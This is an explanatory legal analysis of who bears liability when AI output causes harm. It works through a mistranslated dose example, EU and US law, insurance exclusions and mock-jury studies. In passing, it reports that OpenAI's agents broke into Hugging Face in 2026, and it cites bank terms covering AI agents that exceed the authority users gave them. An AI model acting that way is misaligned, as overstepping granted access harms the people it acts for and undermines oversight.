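Supporters reply that a deployer can negotiate an indemnity from the developer, and can prevent much of the harm without understanding the model, for example by excluding dosage instructions or comparing the numbers automatically. These precautions work well for doses, where the hospital knows what kind of error to look for, but less well for a rare mistranslation of a clinical term, which might appear once at each of 50 hospitals. Each hospital would see an isolated slip, while a developer that collected all 50 reports could recognise a fault in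 its system and fix it for every customer.

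## The case for holding the developer liable

The main reason for holding the developer liable is that it can fix a fault for every customer at once. Suppose 50 hospitals each translate 20,000 leaflets a year with the same system, and one leaflet in 10,000 leads to an overdose that costs a patient 100,000. Patients at each hospital would lose 200,000 a year. If software to compare the numbers in the original and the translation costs 500,000 a year to build and maintain, no hospital will pay for it alone. Without that software, a developer that had to compensate all 100 patients would lose 10 million a year. The hospitals could share the cost, but they would first have to discover that they had the same problem.

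Supporters of developer liability also point out that a developer can run millions of test sentences, far more than any hospital could check. It can then spread the cost of the remaining errors over all its customers by charging slightly more per leaflet. Their claim that only the developer knows how often the system fails is less convincing, because tests do not reproduce everything that hospitals translate. The developer may also never learn that a reviewer corrected a dose, although liability would give it a reason to ask hospitals about such corrections.

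### Software as a product in EU law

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union accepted much of this argument in their 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853). Its preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The directive treats software as a product whether the customer installs it, reaches it through the cloud or pays for it as a subscription, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

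A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells someone else's system under its own brand or develops a product for its own use. A hospital that built its own translation tool could therefore face the same strict liability as a commercial developer. So could a hospital that bought a general system and retrained it for medical texts without the developer's consent, if this made the system riskier and changed its purpose in a way the developer had not foreseen. By contrast, Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who merely uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients does not become a manufacturer, though she remains liable for errors in the letters under the existing rules.

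Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, not what a particular patient hoped for. It also considers how the developer presented the product, how people can foreseeably use it, what its intended users need, and whether it can keep learning after release. A developer that sells a system to hospitals for patient leaflets would have to meet higher expectations than one that sells an app for reading menus.

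One wrong dose would not by itself prove a defect. The developer could argue that nobody expects a translation system to be perfect, and the patient could reply that a system sold for medical texts should at least copy numbers correctly. If the developer later added a number check, that would not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a developer cannot make a defective system safe by warning that its output may contain errors. This is stricter than the American learned intermediary doctrine, which protects a drug maker that has warned the doctor. The directive also counts some misuse as foreseeable use, such as mistakes a machine operator makes through lack of concentration. A person reviewing their 150th AI-generated leaflet of the afternoon could make similar mistakes.

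### Which losses count

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. An injured patient can also claim the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, so the whole 100,000 in the leaflet case could qualify.

The directive does not cover pure financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so it leaves out many of the people whom AI-generated work might harm. A client who loses a lawsuit because of an invented citation has no claim under it, and neither does a job applicant whom a screening system wrongly rejects. The same gap affects people who let AI agents handle their money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will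 bear any resulting losses.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not use it to recover its own costs. But no contract term or national cap on damages can reduce what the developer owes the patient.

### Proving a defect in a system nobody can inspect

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Trade secrets are no longer a complete barrier, because the court can restrict who sees them.

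A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The directive gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A patient might argue that turning 2.5 ml into 25 ml is equally obvious, since no defensible translation would make that change. The same argument would not work for an ambiguous clinical term. Once the patient establishes a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. An overdose is a typical result of a misprinted dose.

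Another presumption is for technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. A patient who sues over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works or why this makes proof difficult. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. A developer cannot use this defence for software that it still controls, for example by sending updates. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the developer knew. This defence looks weak in the leaflet case because number errors in machine translation are well known.

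### When the reviewer missed the error

Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer owes the victim no less because a third party also helped cause the damage. Suppose a court finds that the translation system was defective and that the freelancer carelessly missed the wrong dose. The developer still owes the patient the full 100,000. National law may let the developer recover a share from the freelancer or the hospital, but if the freelancer can pay only 20,000, the developer, not the patient, bears the rest of the freelancer's share.

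The court can reduce the compensation only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault. A patient who suspected that 25 ml was wrong and drank it anyway might receive less. The freelancer works for the hospital, so the freelancer's carelessness does not reduce the patient's compensation.

Review could still help the developer earlier, when the court decides whether the system was defective. The developer might argue that it sold a drafting tool for use with a qualified translator, and that the public can expect safety only when the two are used together. If courts accepted this whenever the instructions mentioned review, developers could avoid Article 13 almost entirely. The provisions on warnings and foreseeable inattention suggest that a developer must design for reviewers who sometimes miss errors. The developer's argument would be stronger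 if the hospital had skipped the review against clear instructions, although a court might find even that foreseeable in a busy hospital.

### Defective software or wrong information?

All of this assumes that the wrong dose results from a defect in a product. The developer could reply that the leaflet contains wrong information, and information is not a product. The closest precedent is the Krone case, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper published advice on treating pain with a plant. According to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*, the column told readers to leave grated horseradish on for 2–5 hours when it should have said 2–5 minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

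The Court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, so neither its publisher nor its printer was liable without fault. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) explains that the Court regarded the advice as a service, which the earlier directive did not cover. Whether a product is defective depends on its inherent characteristics, and the advice was unrelated to the printed paper. The commentary *Product Liability for Information products?* considers the result correct but not all of the arguments for it.

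The two errors are very similar, since the column had only the unit wrong and the leaflet has only the number wrong. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also give the developer some support. Under Recital 13, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Recital 16 makes an exception for files that control machines, such as the design file for a 3D-printed object. A leaflet does not control a machine, and it can hurt someone only if a person reads and follows it.

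The patient can answer that the claim is about the software that produced the leaflet, not the leaflet. The patient can also cite Recital 13, under which software can cause damage "through its execution". The newspaper was sound as printed paper whatever its columnist wrote, but the translation system's function is to translate, so a tendency to drop decimal points is a characteristic of the system itself. Recital 17 also supports the patient, because it treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, even though drivers too have to read and act on that information.

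The patient seems to have the better argument. If harmful text were always mere information, the developer of any AI system whose output is text would escape liability under the directive, which would be odd in a law that expressly covers AI systems. But a court could rule more narrowly, treating a translation system as a tool that malfunctions when its output departs from the source, and a chatbot that gives health advice more like the newspaper columnist. No court has had to decide this under the new directive, which covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

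### National laws and the states that are late

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the Product Liability Directive into effect. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that three countries, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished. It found that another 12 had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress.

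Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law on 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. Austria is late. Consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky found that the government had still not sent parliament a bill.

The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Spain misses the deadline, a patient there would have to rely on older Spanish law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

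The national laws should be nearly identical, since the directive forbids stricter or weaker rules except where it allows a choice. Countries may choose, for example, whether manufacturers are liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to hold them liable, while Germany generally will not. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for helping claimants with proof, though the directive does not expressly permit this.

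### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. This could have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as rejected job applicants. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

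The European Parliament debated the withdrawal of the AI liability proposal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. She said people call such a charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

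Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Her side believes Europe needs less regulation. The Commission withdrew the proposal for similar reasons, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has also defended the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of AI agents.

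Both sides overlook part of the existing law. The new product liability rules already do what the charger comparison describes when a defective AI system injures someone. They leave gaps for financial loss, discrimination, and harm from systems that a company is still testing. The AI Act does not fill those gaps, because it works mainly through duties and fines and gives injured people no general right to compensation. The testing gap has become more prominent since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that several members of parliament, including Axel Voss of the centre-right, see legislative gaps in such incidents. The disagreement therefore does not follow party lines exactly.

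Reviving the old proposal would not create the kind of liability in van Sparrentak's comparison either, because the manufacturer of an exploding charger is liable without proof of fault. The proposal would have made fault easier to prove, but claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

### Suing the developer in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill went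 to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Both it and the RISE Act, which would do nearly the opposite for professional tools, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. In the leaflet case, the developer could therefore still blame the freelancer. Under Article 13 of the EU directive, the freelancer's mistake would not reduce what the patient receives from the developer.

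The federal case *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether people can sue a software vendor directly over decisions its customers make. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and received no offers. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions.

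In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. US discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting candidates to it. She distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's own criteria. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminate.

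*Mobley* covers a kind of harm that the EU directive excludes, but its reasoning might not help the patient with the leaflet. Workday could be an agent because its software allegedly rejected applicants itself. If a recruiter seriously considers every application, the vendor looks more like the supplier of a tool. Approving every rejection without reading it should not have the same effect, because the software is still rejecting the applicants.

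### Unforeseen uses, general-purpose tools and innovation

Critics object that developers cannot prepare for every use of their systems. For example, a small clinic might use a holiday phrase app to translate a discharge leaflet. The EU directive partly addresses this objection by limiting expectations of safety to foreseeable uses, but hospitals use general translation tools so often that the app's developer could hardly claim the clinic's use was unforeseeable. The developer could make the app refuse to translate dosage instructions, which would protect patients better than a warning but leave some without a translation.

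General-purpose models are a harder case, because the same model may draft poems, contracts and medical leaflets. Another company may build the leaflet software on it without telling the model's developer much about the product. Under the directive, the patient can claim the full loss from either company if the model was a defective component that made the finished software defective. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the other company's design or instructions caused the defect. For example, the developer should have a good defence if the leaflet software removed punctuation, including the decimal point, before sending the text to the model.

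Some developers are small businesses or individuals. Januschewsky, who is preparing to release his own app, thinks the new liability matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act does. A one-person developer may be no more able to pay 100,000 than the freelancer. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it lets small software makers agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not recover its losses from them. It allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

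Critics argue that liability hinders innovation because it raises prices and may lead developers to avoid medical customers or languages with few speakers. Supporters reply that if the price includes the expected harm, customers will buy the system only when it is worth using. If machine translation saves a hospital 30 per leaflet and causes patients expected losses of 10, the hospital will still buy it after the developer adds 10 to the price. If it saves only 5, the hospital will stop buying it, which is the better outcome because patients were losing more than the hospital gained. This reply is less persuasive where the alternative is no translation at all, because the benefit then goes to patients and the hospital may not count it when deciding what to pay.

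EU lawmakers expected clearer liability rules to encourage the use of AI, but they had no experience with these rules to confirm it. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the rules' costs and benefits and on the availability of insurance.

Hospitals and reviewers remain liable for their own negligence, and the developer can seek a contribution from them. This helps address another worry among critics, that hospitals will cut review if the developer pays for every error. But to get a contribution, the developer would have to show how carefully the freelancer checked the leaflet, and the hospital keeps most of the records that could prove it.

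## The case for dividing liability by share of fault

Each of the three parties in the leaflet case could have prevented the overdose, but none controlled the whole risk. Supporters of dividing liability conclude that each should pay for its own part of the loss. They think it unfair to make a developer pay for a hospital's impossible deadlines, or a hospital pay for a freelancer who never opened the original. Paying for its own mistakes also gives each party a reason to avoid them.

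Many radiologists seem to support dividing liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, while another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it. Radiologists would benefit from sharing liability, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a literature review, also concludes that the law will have to deal with liability spread across clinicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

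### Dividing the 100,000

Suppose a court finds the freelancer 60% at fault for the overdose, the hospital 30% and the developer 10%. The freelancer then owes 60,000 but can pay only 20,000. The choice of rule determines who bears the loss of the other 40,000.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The patient collects 20,000 from the freelancer, 30,000 from the hospital and 10,000 from the developer, for a total of 60,000. The patient bears the missing 40,000 despite having done nothing wrong.

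Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all 100,000 from any liable defendant that has the money. That defendant can then claim contributions from the others, but can recover at most 20,000 from the freelancer. After contributions, a hospital that paid the whole sum would still bear 70,000 of it, and a developer that did so would bear 50,000 despite being only 10% at fault.

A court can keep the outcome from depending on chance by dividing the unpaid share among the defendants who can pay, in proportion to their fault. The hospital's share of fault was three times the developer's, so it pays 30,000 of the unpaid 40,000 and the developer pays the other 10,000.

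| Rule | Freelancer pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Joint and several, patient collects from the hospital | 20,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint and several, patient collects from the developer | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

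Nguyen and colleagues report that American courts and legislatures that reallocate an unpaid share usually divide it among the solvent defendants in proportion to their fault. They cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), in which a California appeals court rejected an equal split and required two solvent defendants, who were 10% and 40% at fault, to pay 20% and 80% of the loss.

Many US states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault passes a threshold, most commonly 50% or 51%. This does not help the patient with the leaflet, because the only defendant above the threshold is the freelancer, who has no money left. If the hospital had been 60% at fault and the freelancer 30%, the patient could have collected everything from the hospital.

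Whether the translator is a freelancer or an employee matters even more. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an employer is liable for an employee's entire share of fault, even in states with several liability. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a court added the 19% of fault that a jury had assigned to an employee to the employer's own 45%. The total of 64% took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If the translator were on the hospital's staff, the hospital would owe 90,000 and the patient would recover the full loss. A hospital under several liability can therefore cut its bill for the same error to 30,000 by using a freelancer.

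### Who should bear the unpaid share

Defenders of pure several liability say that a defendant should not have to cover the share of another wrongdoer who cannot pay. Joint and several liability can be harsh on a defendant with a very small share of the fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1% at fault for a loss of 100,000 can collect the remaining 99,000 from a defendant who is also 1% at fault, because the main wrongdoer has no money. Under this rule, a small developer could go bankrupt over an error that was almost entirely the hospital's fault.

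But under several liability, the patient instead bears whatever share of the loss the freelancer cannot pay. Unlike the patient, the hospital could have chosen the freelancer, asked about insurance or refused to let a machine translate the leaflet.

Several liability also weakens the hospital's reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, extra review time cost 4 per leaflet and prevented average losses of 10. A hospital that expects to pay 30% of those losses would save only 3, so it will not buy the extra time. With reallocation it expects to pay 60% and would save 6, so the time is worth buying. Supporters of several liability can answer that a court should treat failing to buy such a cheap precaution as serious fault and give the hospital a bigger share. This would work if the hospital expected a share above 40%, but it has to guess its share before anything goes wrong.

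Reallocation therefore seems the better version of this view. It still makes the more careless party pay more, and the patient receives less than full compensation only if nobody at fault can pay. The EU's product liability rules also protect the patient, because a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes.

### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado has written relative fault into a law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It replaced a 2024 law that would have required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to run risk management programmes (Dupree and Bates, 2026, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*). The new Act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits.

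The liability provision, section 6-1-1707, is narrower than the rest of the Act and covers only claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws where software materially influenced the decision. Suppose an employer uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants, and an older applicant proves age discrimination and wins $100,000. The court must divide fault between the employer (the deployer) and the vendor (the developer). If it assigns 70% to the employer and 30% to the vendor, their shares of the award are $70,000 and $30,000.

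The Act does not create any new joint and several liability or change existing law on it, so whether the applicant could collect all 100,000 from the employer depends on other Colorado law. The Act also does not create a new right to sue, so the applicant has to rely on existing anti-discrimination law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act's own duties, such as telling people that software influenced a decision.

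A developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If a vendor sold a tool for scheduling interviews and the employer used it to rank applicants, the vendor is not liable under the provision. The law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* (2026), advises developers to spell out the intended uses in their documentation. Because advertising also counts, a vendor that promotes its tool for ranking applicants cannot avoid liability by leaving that use out of the manual.

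The Act also stops the two companies from undoing the division by contract. If the vendor's contract makes the employer cover every discrimination claim, that clause is void where it covers the vendor's own wrongdoing, and the vendor still owes its 30,000. Dupree and Bates read the ban as covering clauses that indemnify a party for its own violations. On that reading, the vendor could still promise to repay the employer for losses the vendor caused. However, a developer can keep its indemnity clause if the deployer used the software in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the documentation the Act requires. Both sides can also buy insurance.

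The Act gives the reviewer no separate share of fault. People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for meaningful human review, but courts divide fault only "among deployers and developers". If a recruiter on the employer's staff approved the software's rejections unread, a court would presumably count that as the employer's fault, much as it would under vicarious liability. An outside reviewer neither developed nor deployed the software, so their position is less clear. The applicant might have to sue the reviewer under another law, or a court might treat the reviewer's carelessness as part of the employer's fault for choosing them.

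Leaving out the reviewer could greatly increase the other two parties' shares. The Act would not apply to the leaflet, because a wrong dose is not discrimination. But if a court applied the same method to it and ignored the freelancer, the hospital's share would rise from 30% to 75% and the developer's from 10% to 25%.

### Disclaimers and JPMorgan's terms for AI agents

Outside special rules like Colorado's, companies can agree to divide liability in a way that has little to do with fault. Suppose the hospital pays the patient the full 100,000, but its contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at 5,000. If the cap covers contribution claims, the hospital recovers 20,000 from the freelancer and 5,000 from the developer, and bears 75,000. Without the cap, the developer would owe 10,000, because the court found it 10% at fault.

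Warnings to users may also protect developers. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, there is little precedent for holding the organisations behind large language models liable for bad medical advice, partly because many models include disclaimers or advice to consult a professional. A disclaimer addressed to a doctor does not bind the patient, but it helps the developer argue that the doctor should have checked the output.

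JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* are unusually direct about AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. The terms cover agents that customers and other outsiders bring to the bank's systems, not ones the bank supplies. Under them, anyone who uses such an agent is responsible for its errors, including when it misinterprets instructions or "exceeds the authority you gave it". A customer who told an agent to pay one bill could therefore bear the loss if it paid ten.

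This goes further than holding a reviewer liable for a sign-off, because the customer may never have approved the payment. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) describes a different arrangement at the German company Scalable Capital, which opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. The assistants could not make payments or withdraw money, and customers had to approve each trade, which gave them a chance to stop a bad one.

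JPMorgan also requires every agent to answer truthfully when anyone asks whether it is AI. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* objects that no language model can do this every time, so a customer could break the terms without making a mistake. PromptArmor is a security company and has an interest in making such terms sound alarming, but the objection is reasonable. In practice, few customers may have the chance to break this rule. Hong reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of the security risk.

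The bank's terms do not remove its legal responsibilities to customers, but the law may protect them less than they expect. US rules normally limit consumers' losses from unauthorised payments. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, warns that this limit may not apply when an AI agent makes the payment. A consumer who gives another person a card or login details may be liable for payments the consumer never intended, and the same could be true when the consumer gives them to an AI agent. The customer could still try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but the developer's own terms may exclude such losses.

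### AI exclusions in professional insurance

With enough insurance, the freelancer could pay the full 60,000 share, but insurers are becoming more reluctant to provide that cover. Many older policies covered claims involving AI without mentioning it, which the law firm Fenwick calls "silent AI" coverage. Insurers are now adding exclusions and narrowing definitions, and Fenwick warns that some businesses may find that none of their policies covers a particular AI loss. In *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, Jeziorski (2026) reports that sweeping exclusions are entering renewals of cyber insurance, general liability insurance, and errors and omissions insurance, which a translator would buy to cover professional mistakes.

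The insurer Berkley has gone furthest, introducing an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for errors and omissions policies and policies that protect company directors and trustees, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan say absolute exclusions remove cover for any claim that involves the use, development or deployment of AI. A careful human check would not restore the cover, because the claim would still involve an AI draft. A translator who edits machine translations for a living could therefore pay for a policy that excludes most of their work.

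If 15,000 of the freelancer's 20,000 was to come from insurance and the policy now excludes AI, the freelancer can pay only 5,000. Under several liability, the patient's total falls from 60,000 to 45,000. With reallocation, the patient still receives 100,000, but the hospital's payment rises from 60,000 to 71,250 and the developer's from 20,000 to 23,750. Either the patient or the other defendants lose money because of an exclusion they had no say in.

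The Insurance Services Office, an American company that writes standard policy forms, has issued three optional AI clauses for general liability policies, which cover injuries to the public among other things. According to the blog Policyholder Pulse, one clause excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries arising out of generative AI. A small business whose policy included that clause might not be covered if its AI-generated leaflet led to an injury.

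It is too early to say how common these exclusions will become. Insurance Journal reports that insurers are still deciding, and that policyholders may influence them through what they buy and how they negotiate. Large hospitals can negotiate their renewals, but a freelancer usually has to take the standard policy or go without. Francis-Pike and colleagues note that some insurers are considering narrower AI cover instead of a blanket exclusion.

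### Where jurors put the machine's share of blame

Dividing a loss by fault also requires somebody to set the percentages. In American trials, a jury often does this, and jurors may want to blame the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 199 American adults acting as mock jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, in which generative AI contributed to a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript or the deletion of business data.

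Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the deployer had also helped cause the harm. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

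Three participants who judged the leaked manuscript reassigned the AI's share of fault in different ways. All three first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One then moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another increased the other shares roughly in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%. If the loss were 100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would be entitled to 90,000, 88,000 or 75,000, respectively.

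Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) shifted at least part of its share to the victim, the user or both. That figure is based on the assumption that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's blame. If a proportional increase for everyone is treated as neutral instead, the victim or user took on more than a proportional increase in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Even the lower figure is a concern for anyone who signs off on AI output, because people seem willing to shift some of the AI's blame to the nearest human.

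Participants were also better at ranking the parties by fault than at giving each a percentage. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When their answers made one party look worse than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when their answers for two parties were identical, the two shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

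This imprecision matters most under several liability. Suppose two juries hear the same evidence, and one finds the hospital 30% at fault while the other finds it 45% at fault, with the difference coming from the freelancer's share. The patient receives 60,000 in the first case and 75,000 in the second. Under joint and several liability or reallocation, the patient receives 100,000 in both.

Critics of joint and several liability worry that jurors will invent a little fault for a rich defendant so that the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by teaching some participants a rule that made a company liable for everything once its share of fault reached a threshold, and showing them how the percentages they assigned changed the payments. Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not learned the rule. One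 participant did raise the deployer's share from 10% to exactly the 51% threshold. Across all the rules combined, judgments shifted slightly in the victim's favour, but no single rule had a clear effect.

The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon generally apply several liability but make exceptions for pollution and hazardous substances. The proposal would protect a victim when jurors shift blame from the AI to a user with little money, but not when they blame the victim, whose own share of fault would still reduce the compensation.

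### Radiologists who overrule the machine

The users in those cases were not professional reviewers, so several experiments about radiologists are closer to the freelancer's position. These experiments asked participants whether the radiologist was liable, not what percentage of the fault was the radiologist's. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When the case did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had overruled the AI.

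Telling participants how reliable the AI was changed these results. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they know its error rate. The developer's test results are therefore useful to a reviewer as evidence in court, as well as at work.

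The order of work also affects how people judge liability. In a 2026 experiment with 282 people, again about a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after one reading and 53% after two, although the radiologist reached the same wrong answer in both versions. A hospital that pays for the extra reading may therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk even when the reading does not help the patient.

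Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a similar preference for agreement in cancer treatment. They asked American and German adults and German physicians to judge a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans gave the doctor 5.45 for accepting the AI's advice when it matched standard care and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it scored about the same. The German physicians also preferred a doctor who accepted standard advice, so the pattern is not limited to jurors without medical training. This matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

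The American results are more credible because they match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). However, Tacconelli and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024, and people's trust in AI may have changed now that many use it every day.

The freelancer with the leaflet agreed with a machine that was wrong. In the first radiology experiment, jurors found against doctors who did the same slightly less often than against doctors who had no AI. A translator should not expect the same sympathy. When a machine and a doctor both miss a bleed, jurors may reasonably infer that it was hard to see, but they have no similar reason to think "2.5 ml" was hard to read because a machine failed to copy it.

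Mock juries are limited evidence about real cases. Participants read short written accounts, while real jurors hear witnesses and rival experts and must agree with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury, which is partly why the researchers used invented cases. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that the two-reading study cannot predict real outcomes and did not test cases in which the AI missed the abnormality. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions, the experiments are good evidence that a detail such as a second reading can change people's judgments. But none of the experiments asked participants to divide fault among a developer, a deployer and a separate reviewer, so they cannot show what percentage of fault a court would assign to the freelancer.

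### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury has divided fault between an AI developer and the person who was supposed to supervise its system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver assistance system. While he was bent down looking for his dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

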